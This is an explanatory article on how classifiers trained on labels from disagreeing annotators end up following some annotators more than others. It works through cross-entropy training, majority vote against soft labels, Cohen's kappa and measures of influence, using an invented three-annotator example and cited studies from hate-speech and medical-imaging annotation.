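# Learning from disagreeing annotators: whose judgements a neural network follows

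## Why annotators disagree and what a classifier is trained on

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might label a social-media post as hateful or not, or a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia or not. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect examples (items), have people (annotators) label them, and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. Many projects give the same item to several annotators, because any one person makes mistakes and some questions have no obvious answer. The annotators often label it differently. An item is contested if at least two annotators gave it different labels. The finished classifier still has to assign a class to contested items and to new inputs that resemble them, and its output will match some annotators' judgement better than others'.

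Annotators also disagree when they compare two answers and pick the better one to train language models on human feedback. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributes fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error.

### How training uses a label

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce training through logistic regression, a classifier small enough to work through by hand. A neural network resembles many of these stacked together. Logistic regression takes a few numbers that describe an item, such as the counts of positive and negative words in a film review. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number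 to a value between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the predicted probability that the item belongs to the class. The classifier usually chooses the class when p exceeds 0.5. A neural network computes its own descriptive numbers in its earlier layers, and training adjusts the weights of those layers too.

Training needs a measure of how far p lies from the label. Write y = 1 for "hateful" and y = 0 for "not hateful". The standard measure is the cross-entropy loss:

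L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For one film review, Jurafsky and Martin's classifier gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. If the label is "positive", the loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36. If the label is "negative", the loss is −log 0.30, or 1.2. The text and the weights are the same in both cases, so the difference in loss comes only from the label.

Training then lowers the loss by gradient descent. For a single item, the slope of the loss with respect to one weight is (p − y)x, where x is the number that the weight multiplies. The annotator's judgement enters this calculation only through y. Each gradient step subtracts from every weight its slope times a small preset number called the learning rate. In the textbook's worked example, all weights start at zero, so p is 0.5. The item is a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones, and the learning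 rate is 0.1. One step takes the two weights to 0.15 and 0.10 and the bias to 0.05. If an annotator had labelled the review "negative", the same step would have taken them to −0.15, −0.10 and −0.05.

In practice the program averages the slopes over a small group of items, a mini-batch, before each step. One pass through all the training items is an epoch, and training normally runs for several. Developers also save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints. They use one set of items held out of training to choose between checkpoints and another, the test set, to measure the one they chose. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, used a typical set-up to train networks to detect sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. They put 20% of the comments aside for testing and held out 15% of the remainder to choose a checkpoint. They trained in batches of 16 comments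 for up to five epochs. The same annotators labelled the held-out comments and the training comments, so their judgements also affected which checkpoint was kept.

### From a table of labels to a training target

The annotators' labels form a table with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. A dash marks an item that the annotator did not label.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Majority vote | Soft label (share "hateful") |
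|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | hateful | hateful | – | hateful | – | hateful | 1 |
| Post 2 | – | not | hateful | – | hateful | hateful | 2/3 |
| Post 3 | not | – | not | – | hateful | not | 1/3 |
| Post 4 | – | not | – | not | not | not | 0 |

Real tables are emptier than this one. Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset has 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and nine annotators, three for each dialect. Two-thirds of its cells are empty, and no comment was labelled by both a Saudi and an Egyptian annotator. The dataset is still unusually full. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that other datasets spread their labels thinly over thousands of annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) looked at eleven English datasets of hate speech and other abuse and found that few had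 more than five annotators per item. One study collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 items.

The loss above takes one value of y per item, so the labels in each row of the table have to be combined into one. Doing this by majority vote or a statistical method was still the most widely adopted solution when Plank (2022) reviewed the field in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*. Majority vote keeps the label that most annotators chose, so a two-to-one split produces the same training target as a unanimous verdict. In the Arabic data, all three annotators labelled 24.3% of the comments sexist, and two of the three did so for another 18.1%. Roughly four in ten of the comments that majority vote marks as sexist therefore had a dissenter.

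A soft label gives each class the share of annotators who chose it, so a comment that two out of three annotators labelled "sexist" has a target of two-thirds for that class. The cross-entropy formula stays the same, except that y can now take values between 0 and 1. A soft label doesn't record who chose which class, so two posts can have the same target of one-third even if a different annotator dissented on each. To keep that information, a developer has to leave the annotators' columns in the table separate.

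### Mistakes, ambiguous items and differing standards

Annotators give different labels for at least three reasons, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with made-up examples. The first is error, as when a tired or distracted annotator marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as false despite knowing better. The second is ambiguity. Whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive depends on context the annotator doesn't have, and the same person may answer differently on different days. The third is differing standards. One annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another never does, and both would stand by their answers on a second look. Some methods for training on such data assume that one true label exists behind this last kind of disagreement, while others do not.

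Why annotators disagree matters to the people who run annotation projects. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) separate ambiguous instructions, which can be improved, from items that contain too little information for anyone to label. They also cite research on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as mistakes and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

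A single label doesn't show why an annotator chose it, but asking the same question again can help. An annotator who slipped, or who wavers over an ambiguous item, will sometimes contradict their earlier answer, while one with a different standard will repeat it. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 papers reporting such a test, out of more than 80,000 in an archive of computational linguistics. The dataset that Chew and colleagues analysed includes a more thorough check. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If an annotator rejects their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake, but if they still accept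 it and a colleague rejects it, the disagreement looks more like a real difference of interpretation.

Bazaid and Zubiaga showed their annotators 96 comments a second time, and on average the annotators gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time. Yet the three annotators of a comment disagreed on 34.1% of the whole dataset. Suppose that disagreement came only from slips and wavering, so that all three annotators had the same probability q of labelling a given comment sexist. One annotator would contradict themselves on a repeat with probability 2q(1 − q), and the three would disagree with probability 3q(1 − q), which is 1.5 times as high. A self-contradiction rate of 6.6% should then go with disagreement on about 10% of comments. Most of the remaining 24 percentage points must come from stable differences between the annotators, unless the 96 comments were unusually easy or the annotators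 remembered their first answers. Stable differences need not be differences of values, since two people can each settle on a different reading of an ambiguous sentence and keep to it.

The annotators also differed in how often they used the label "sexist". The three Moroccan annotators labelled the same comments, and the share they called sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the annotators set different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because every annotator in the project scored at least 95% on clear-cut test comments, though Bazaid and Zubiaga note that such comments do not test where a threshold lies.

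### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is the share of items to which they gave the same label. It can mislead, because two people who both rarely choose "hateful" will agree on most posts even if they pick their hateful posts at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each used every label as often as they did but chose labels independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

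Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. Both label 30 of them "hateful" and 50 "not hateful". They disagree on the other 20, and each labels 10 of those "hateful". The observed agreement p_o is then 0.80. Each said "hateful" 40 times, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and κ = 0.28/0.48, about 0.58. If hateful posts were rarer, with 5 joint "hateful" labels and 75 joint "not hateful" ones, the same 20 disagreements would give a κ of only 0.22. Comparing κ between datasets is therefore risky.

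Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for more than two annotators, is 0.53 for the Arabic comments. Neither statistic measures whether the labels are right. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree closely while all misreading the concept in the same way.

### Instructions that impose a standard and instructions that ask for a view

How much annotators disagree also depends on their instructions. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Prescriptive instructions require annotators to apply one standard, set out in written guidelines, whatever they think themselves. A company that moderates posts under its own content policy needs such labels. Descriptive instructions encourage annotators to give their own views, which suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions vary.

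Röttger and colleagues compared descriptive and prescriptive annotation by having three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group had detailed guidelines to consult and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

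| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the two low kappas would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. The gap between the groups does not depend on this selection, since all three labelled the same posts. The short definition given to the control group did not raise agreement, and the posts that divided this group did not differ systematically from those that divided the descriptive group. This suggests that people given a brief definition mostly rely on their own view.

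Disagreement over an item therefore means different things in different datasets. Under prescriptive instructions, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines themselves are at fault, and majority vote is a reasonable fix. But the disagreement may be what the project set out to record if the instructions are descriptive, and majority vote then discards it. Many datasets fall in between, with a brief definition and no stated policy on personal judgement. Even thorough guidelines leave room for disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators had a definition of sexism, eight illustrated types and pairs of similar sexist and non-sexist comments, and they still disagreed on a third of the data.

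### Ann, Ben and Cho

A small invented dataset helps show how different training methods handle disagreement. Three annotators, Ann, Ben and Cho, each label all 1,000 posts as hateful or not. They agree on 800 posts. On each of the other 200, one annotator disagrees with the other two, and each annotator does so on a recognisable kind of post.

| Kind of post | Number | Who dissents | Whose label wins the majority vote |
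|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested posts | 800 | nobody | all three |
| Sarcastic remarks about a group, without slurs | 120 | Cho, who says "hateful" | Ann and Ben |
| Posts that quote a slur | 50 | Ben | Ann and Cho |
| Insults aimed at politicians | 30 | Ann | Ben and Cho |

Ann and Ben give the same label to 920 posts, Ann and Cho to 850, and Ben and Cho to 830. Cho alone labels 120 sarcastic posts "hateful". Majority vote labels all of these posts "not hateful", while soft labels give each one a target of one-third "hateful".

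Cho's 120 dissents are all on sarcastic remarks of one type, so a network can in principle learn to recognise such posts from their text, whichever label it then gives them. If Cho had instead clicked the wrong button on 120 random posts, nothing in the wording would distinguish them, and a network could not predict which new posts Cho would mislabel.

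## What it means for a network to follow an annotator

Suppose a developer trains a network on posts labelled by Ann, Ben and Cho, and the network gives every post its majority label. The claim that this network "follows Ann" can mean four things, and checking each one requires different data.

| Sense | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often does the prediction match Ann's label? | Predictions and Ann's labels for the same items |
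| Assigned weight | How much does the training method count Ann's labels? | The training method and any weights it estimated |
| Influence | How would the network change without Ann's labels? | The full table of labels, and a way to retrain or to estimate the result |
| Reliance on the same evidence | Do the network's prediction and Ann's label rest on the same parts of the post? | The words Ann marked as evidence, and a score for how much each word contributed to the prediction |

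### Agreement

Agreement is the share of an annotator's items on which the network predicts that annotator's label:

agreement(a) = (1/n_a) Σ 1[ŷ_i = y_ia]

Here n_a is the number of items that annotator a labelled, ŷ_i is the predicted class of item i, and y_ia is the annotator's label. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Ann dissents from the majority on 30 posts, Ben on 50 and Cho on 120, which gives these figures for a network that reproduces the majority vote:

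| | All 1,000 posts | 200 contested posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 97% | 85% |
| Ben | 95% | 75% |
| Cho | 88% | 40% |

The network's agreement with the three annotators can differ only on contested posts, because on an uncontested post all three gave the same label and the network matches all of them or none. The 800 uncontested posts add the same number of matches to every row, which shrinks the gaps in overall agreement. Ann and Cho are 45 points apart on contested posts but only 9 points apart overall, because contested posts make up a fifth of the data. A developer who sees only the first column might conclude that the network serves everyone about equally well.

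When annotators label different items, one may score higher only because their items were easier. A fairer comparison of two annotators uses only the items that both labelled and on which they differ. Ann and Cho differ on 150 posts, and the network's label matches Ann's on 120 of them. Some pairs, such as the Saudi and Egyptian annotators in Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, have no such items.

With more than two classes, the network's prediction can also match neither annotator's label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. If one annotator chooses "hate speech" and another "offensive", a prediction of "normal" matches neither.

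### Assigned weight

Many training methods multiply each annotator's part of the loss by a weight w_a. The loss for one item is then the weighted sum

Σ w_a L(p, y_a)

where L is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section and the sum runs over the annotators who labelled the item. Equal weights give the same result as training on the soft label. If Ann and Ben had a weight of 1 and Cho a weight of 3, the target for the sarcastic posts would rise from 1/3 to 3/5 "hateful", and Cho would win all 120 of them.

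The developer may choose the weights, or an algorithm may estimate them from the labels. Rules about whose data to include also set weights. One of the networks in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* has a separate output layer, or annotator head, for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, and none for the rest. If every label has equal weight, someone who labelled 5,000 posts has 100 times the total weight of someone who labelled 50. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, warn that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset can end up reflecting its most prolific annotators.

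A large weight on the loss doesn't guarantee a large effect on the network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades later if the network can separate the training data. Once a network fits every label almost perfectly, each loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by three makes little difference. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in image classifiers. By contrast, a linear model trained on data it could not separate kept favouring the class with the higher weight.

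Both experiments weighted classes of items, but the same reasoning applies to weighting annotators. If each post has only one annotator, a large network may fit all the labels, and the weights will then matter less and less as training continues. But if two annotators give the same post opposite labels, no prediction can fit both, so the weights still matter. If Ann says "not hateful" with weight w_A and Cho says "hateful" with weight w_C, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of "hateful" is p = w_C/(w_A + w_C), however long training lasts.

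### Influence

To measure influence, one compares the trained network with the network that the same procedure would have produced without the annotator's labels. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, define the effect of removing a group S of training examples as

influence(S) = f(θ without S) − f(θ)

Here θ is the trained network's weights, and "θ without S" is the weights after retraining without the group S. The investigator chooses f, which could be the loss on a test post or the predicted probability that a post is hateful. When the definition is applied to Ann, S is all of her labels. The developer deletes them, recomputes the majority votes or soft labels from the remaining columns, retrains, and compares f for the two networks.

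The result depends on the choice of f, since removing an annotator may move a probability from 0.4 to 0.1 without changing the predicted class. It also depends on chance, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the items in random order. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that two networks trained on identical data can differ in their predictions, so a reliable figure needs an average over several training runs. Influence functions take less computation because they estimate the change without retraining.

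### Reliance on the same evidence

Two people, or a person and a network, can give a post the same label because of different words in it. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, had 744 annotators from six demographic groups label short texts and mark the words that supported their choice. For 16 networks, they scored how much each word contributed to the prediction, which is called an attribution map, and took the highest-scoring words as the network's evidence. They compared the annotators' words with the networks' only on texts that all six groups had given the same label, since people who choose different labels will naturally mark different words.

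One of their measures is token-F1:

token-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the network's words that the annotator also marked, and R is the share of the annotator's words that are also among the network's. The other measure divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in either set, and counts the text as a match if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose Ann marks three words of a post, the network's map also yields three, and two of them are the same. Token-F1 is then 2/3. The two sets contain four different words in total, so the second measure gives 2/4, which is just enough for a match.

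With one of the two methods for computing attribution maps, token-F1 averaged only 0.29 across the 16 networks. Jakobsen and colleagues also found that high agreement with a group's labels was not associated with high agreement on its evidence. However, attribution maps are estimates, and the two methods often produce uncorrelated scores, so low overlap may reflect a poor map as well as a real difference in evidence.

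### Why agreement does not show influence

Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure, so it is tempting to infer the others from it: "the network agrees most with Ann, so it learned most from Ann." Written out in full, the argument is:

1. On contested items, the network's predictions match Ann's labels more often than Ben's or Cho's.
2. The developer used Ann's labels to build the network.
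3. Without Ann's labels, the network would match Ann less often.
4. Removing Ann's labels would change the network more than removing Ben's or Cho's.
5. Therefore the network learned most from Ann.

The agreement figures establish only the first premise.

Dana is a bystander who reads the 1,000 posts after training has finished and happens to choose the majority label every time. The network agrees with Dana on 100% of the contested posts, more than with Ann, yet Dana's labels had no weight and no influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that training examples "can only influence a model if they are used during training". This case also assumes that the developer did not use Dana's labels to choose a checkpoint.

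In political theorists' terms, Dana has luck but no decisiveness. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote Brian Barry's definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Barry calls the increase in that probability when you do try "decisiveness".

Lukes and Haglund object to treating luck in this sense as an accident when the same people keep getting what they want, because the way a society distributes power may explain the pattern. In annotation, hiring can play a similar role. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, and they note that workers in the United States on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young. An outsider who resembles the people developers usually hire can expect high agreement with the network because of that hiring, without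 ever labelling a post.

**Two annotators who always agree.** Suppose a fourth annotator, Amy, gives every post the same label as Ann, and a coin toss settles tied votes. Ann, Amy and one other annotator now outvote the dissenter on the sarcastic posts and on those that quote a slur. The votes on the 30 insults aimed at politicians are tied, so the coin toss will give about 15 of them Ann's label. The network will match Ann on about 185 of the 200 contested posts, or 92.5%.

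If the developer removes Ann's labels, Amy's remain and the network still matches Ann on 85%. By Barry's division, 85 points of Ann's agreement are luck and 7.5 are decisiveness. The same holds for Amy. If the developer removes both, Ben and Cho tie on 170 posts and outvote Ann's view on the other 30, so agreement with Ann drops to about 42.5%. Removing both lowers agreement by 50 points, far more than the two single removals combined. Hammoudeh and Lowd report this pattern for related training examples in general. Heo and colleagues describe the counterpart for near-duplicates, where adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. A small effect from removing one annotator therefore doesn't show that the annotator's view had little effect, since someone else may have supplied the same view.

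**An annotator who is always outvoted.** Suppose an idealised network, trained on soft labels from the original three annotators, recognises the kind of post and predicts exactly the share of annotators who called that kind hateful. For the sarcastic posts it predicts 1/3, which is below 0.5, so it classes them as "not hateful" and disagrees with Cho every time. Without Cho's labels the prediction would be 0, a change of 1/3. Without Ann's it would be 1/2, a change of 1/6. Cho's labels therefore have twice the effect of Ann's on these posts, even though the network always agrees with Ann and never with Cho.

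Repeating the calculation for all 200 contested posts gives the average change in predicted probability after removing each annotator. For comparison, the table includes a network trained on majority votes, with ties again broken by coin toss.

| | Agreement on contested posts | Average change, majority-vote training | Average change, soft-label training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 85% | 0.43 | 0.19 |
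| Ben | 75% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Cho | 40% | 0.20 | 0.27 |

When a network is trained on majority votes, the annotator it agrees with most also has the most influence on it, but the order of influence reverses when it is trained on soft labels. Both networks assign the same class to every post, so their agreement figures are identical and can't be used to determine which annotator has the most influence.

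If a platform sends every post with a probability above 0.3 to a human moderator, the moderator sees the sarcastic posts because Cho's labels raised their probability.

Voting theory gives some support for inferring influence from agreement. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the difference that changing their vote makes to the probability of an outcome, and satisfaction as the probability that the outcome matches their vote. If everyone votes by an independent coin flip, power equals twice the probability of satisfaction, minus one, so either can be calculated from the other. But annotators who read the same post do not vote independently. In Gelman's example of a committee where 90% of the members vote Yes, those members are satisfied with the outcome, but none of them could have changed it alone.

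### Identical labels, different grounds

Two more annotators, Ed and Fay, could follow different rules and still label every training post identically. Ed labels a post "hateful" if it contains a slur, and Fay does so if it attacks a group. In the training data, the posts that contain slurs are exactly the posts that attack a group. Swapping Ed's and Fay's columns would leave the table of labels unchanged, so no calculation from the labels and the network can show that the network follows one of them more than the other. Both must have the same agreement with the network on these posts, the same influence on it, and the same weight in any estimate made from the labels alone.

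If a new post attacks a group in polite language, Fay will call it hateful and Ed won't. The network's label will depend on whether it learned to respond to slurs or to attacks. A developer can find out which it learned by collecting labels for such posts. Asking Ed and Fay to mark the evidence for their labels could reveal earlier that they use different criteria.

Such differences are common in natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or leaves it open. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that in about 13% of 122 items, annotators chose the same label but gave very different explanations. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted explanations from two datasets into eight kinds of reasoning. Even when all four annotators of an item chose the same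 label, their average agreement on the kind of reasoning was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in the other, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. One annotator relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. Hong and colleagues also found annotators who gave similar explanations but chose different labels. A network could likewise respond to the same words that strike Cho as hateful and still predict "not hateful".

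*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) shows that annotators who agree on a label can disagree when the evidence changes. Five annotators judged a statement against a photo caption and later against the photo itself. They were unanimous on 105 of the 225 captions, and the published counts imply that at least 50 of those items became contested with the photo. The study deliberately included many items whose answer the photo was likely to change, so ordinary data would probably show a smaller effect. In 170 items where the pattern of disagreement changed, annotators kept their label but gave a different reason for it in 157 of the 850 pairs of judgements.

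### Matching each annotator but not the differences between them

A network that predicts a separate label for each annotator can score well on every annotator and still misrepresent how their labels relate to one another. Suppose it predicts the majority label for Ann, Ben and Cho, and is right 97%, 95% and 88% of the time respectively. Its predictions imply that the three never disagree, but Ben and Cho give different labels to 17% of the posts.

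*Let's agree to disagree* (Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues, 2019) reports a milder form of this error with medical images. Six trained annotators classified small lesions in brain scans, and the researchers trained networks to predict each person's labels. Networks that learned the six sets of labels without a link to the consensus exaggerated how much the annotators agreed with one another. The exaggeration faded when training also required the average of the six predictions to match a separate prediction of the consensus. Testing whether a network preserves the differences between annotators therefore requires comparing pairs of annotators as well as checking each one separately.

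### Whether an annotator has one judgement to follow

All four senses assume that an annotator's judgements are stable. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators repeated their own labels 93.4% of the time, but other projects have found much less consistency. In *Who Said What* (2017), experts who saw the same medical image again later gave it the same label 70.7% of the time. Different experts agreed 55.4% of the time.

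A network can agree with an inconsistent annotator more often than the annotator agrees with their own earlier labels. Suppose an annotator labels each post as hateful or not, and gives their more likely answer with probability q on every post. Two independent answers to the same post then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². If that probability is 70.7%, q is about 0.82. A network that always predicted the more likely answer would match about 82% of the annotator's labels, while the annotator would repeat only 70.7% of them. Such a network follows the annotator's tendency on each post, and individual labels depart from that tendency by chance.

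An annotator's tendency is harder to handle when it changes over time. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two annotators who scored the same texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either person's new scores correlated with their own old ones. A network trained on one annotator's first scores might fit neither person's later view. In the brain-scan project, the two annotators whose labels looked inconsistent told Sudre and colleagues that they had undergone clinical retraining, which may explain the shift.

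The most extreme figures come from Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Cohen's kappa between the expert's three sets of labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, although the segment boundaries were much more stable. The study covers one reader and an unusually abstract set of labels. In two of the myths, many of the changes moved the start of a function by a single step, which counts as full disagreement under kappa.

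An annotator's judgement can also depend on the purpose of the question. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged the same items either as a matter of fact or as a possible breach of a rule. In their example, an annotator might decide whether an outfit fits a description or whether it breaks a dress code that bans such outfits. Annotators were less willing to report a breach than the facts that would amount to one. A network that reproduces their factual answers would therefore find more breaches than the annotators would.

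## What ordinary training does with conflicting labels

Ordinary training doesn't use information about who gave each label, but the resulting network still depends heavily on who the annotators were. This is clearest when one person provides all the labels.

### Networks trained on one annotator's labels

In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022) had five neuropathologists label the same 20,099 images of brain tissue. Each image showed a possible deposit of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The experts marked it as a cored plaque, a diffuse plaque, a deposit in a blood vessel, or any combination of these. They often disagreed. Of the images that at least one expert marked as cored, only 11% were marked as cored by all five, and 44% by just one.

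The researchers then trained separate networks of the same design on each expert's labels and tested them on other tissue slides. They scored the networks mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the images and, for random guessing, equals the share of images that are positive. For cored plaques, the networks averaged 0.67 against their own expert's labels, compared with 0.06 for guessing. Networks also tended to agree more when their experts did, which suggests that each network had learned some of its expert's personal habits.

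Wong and colleagues also trained networks on a consensus, which counted a class as present if at least two of the five experts had marked it. Six months later the experts labelled another 10,511 images, some new and some repeated. On average, the consensus network predicted an expert's new labels better than the network trained on that expert's own earlier labels, except for cored plaques. Labels for that class were the most idiosyncratic, and the networks trained on individual experts scored slightly higher. One expert's labels contain slips and few examples of the rarer deposits, so colleagues' labels probably help when the colleagues share that expert's standard.

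In *Efficient Noninvasive FHB Estimation using RGB Images*, Rößle, Prey and colleagues (2023) had two annotators score photographs of wheat plots for the severity of a fungal infection. Annotator 1 used the upper end of the scale far more, putting 23% of the plots in the 2021 photographs in the three most severe of nine levels, compared with 6% for annotator 2. The researchers merged the nine levels into six and measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.68 on the 2020 photographs and 0.40 on those from 2021. A network trained on annotator 1's scores agreed with that annotator more closely than annotator 2 did, at 0.76 and 0.62. The figures for the network trained on annotator 2's scores were 0.70 and 0.59, but the published table and text disagree about which annotator these figures refer to.

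These kappas do not prove that the networks learned individual annotators' habits. A network might agree with annotator 1 more than annotator 2 does merely because its scores fluctuate less than annotator 2's. Testing each network against both annotators can help distinguish these explanations.

*The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues, 2019) reports this test on 21 brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis. Two annotators, with four and ten years of experience, had outlined the lesions in every scan. The researchers trained a separate network of the same design on each annotator's outlines and measured overlap with the Dice score, which applies the token-F1 formula from the previous section to areas instead of words.

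| | Overlap with annotator 1 | Overlap with annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on annotator 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Network trained on annotator 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The two annotators' outlines overlapped by 0.73. Each network therefore matched its own annotator well and the other about as poorly as the two people matched each other. Lower fluctuation alone would have raised all four figures.

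The networks also differed from each other more consistently than the annotators did. Annotator 1, who was less experienced, marked a smaller total lesion volume than annotator 2 in 15 of the 21 scans. The network trained on annotator 1 gave the smaller volume in 20 of them. Shwartzman and colleagues call this a worrisome amplification of the bias between annotators, because doctors use lesion volume to judge how severe the disease is. They found a similar but smaller change in 28 scans of brain haemorrhages, which one radiologist had outlined both by hand and with a semi-automatic tool. The hand-drawn outlines gave the larger volume in 27 scans, and the network trained on them did so in all 28. Weaker evidence comes from a classifier trained to tell the two annotators' lesion outlines apart. It was right 90% of the time on the annotators' outlines and 93% on the networks', a difference no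 larger than the spread between runs.

### The average that training converges to

With several annotators, the result follows from the cross-entropy loss. Take all the labels that annotators gave to posts of one kind, meaning posts similar enough for the network to give them the same probability p of being hateful. If k of the n labels are "hateful", the total loss on them is

L = −[k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)]

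The slope of the loss with respect to p is −k/p + (n − k)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = k/n. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of "hateful" labels.

The share can be split by annotator. Suppose annotator a gave n_a of the n labels and calls posts of this kind hateful with frequency h_a. Then k is the sum of n_a h_a over the annotators, and

p = Σ (n_a / n) h_a

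The network's prediction is an average of the annotators' frequencies, weighted by each annotator's share of the labels on similar items. These weights follow from who labelled what, without anyone choosing them. The same holds for any number of classes if h_a is a list of frequencies, one for each class.

On the 120 sarcastic posts, Ann, Ben and Cho each supply a third of the labels, and only Cho's are "hateful". The average label is therefore 1/3, which is the prediction the previous section assumed, and the network classifies these posts as the majority does.

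The derivation assumes that the network has enough capacity, and enough examples, to recognise each kind of post. If it cannot tell the sarcastic posts from 480 harmless ones, for instance, it will average the labels of all 600. Cho's "hateful" labels are then 120 out of 1,800, and the predicted probability falls to 0.07. Training must also run long enough to reach the minimum but stop before the network memorises individual labels, because a network that has memorised a post's label no longer averages it with the labels of similar posts.

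Other loss functions can lead to a different compromise. Rößle and colleagues trained their networks to minimise the distance between the predicted and the given score. That loss is lowest at the median of the scores, so a dissenting minority may not affect the prediction. With this loss, the best prediction for the sarcastic posts would be 0.

### When one annotator supplies more of the labels

Suppose that Cho still labels every post, but Ann and Ben each label only a random 40%. For every 100 sarcastic posts, there are then 100 labels from Cho and about 40 each from Ann and Ben. Cho's share is 100/180, or 56%, so the network predicts "hateful" with probability 0.56. Cho's label is now the more probable one, although nobody's opinion has changed. If Ann and Ben each label a fraction r of the posts, this happens whenever r is below one half.

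The effect extends to the other contested posts, where another annotator already agreed with Cho. The network's predictions now match Cho's view on all 200. The next table compares the network's predictions with the labels each annotator would give if asked about every contested post.

| | Agreement when all three label everything | Agreement when Ann and Ben label 40% each |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 85% | 25% |
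| Ben | 75% | 15% |
| Cho | 40% | 100% |

The 56% applies if the developer treats every label as a separate training example. If the developer combines each post's labels first, the figure changes, because a post with one label then counts as much as a post with three. Ann and Ben both skip 36% of the posts, exactly one of them labels 48%, and both label 16%. If the developer averages each post's labels into a soft label, the mean soft label is 0.36 × 1 + 0.48 × 1/2 + 0.16 × 1/3, or about 0.65. With majority vote and a coin toss for ties, 60% of the sarcastic posts get the label "hateful". All three figures are above half, so Cho's judgement prevails under each method.

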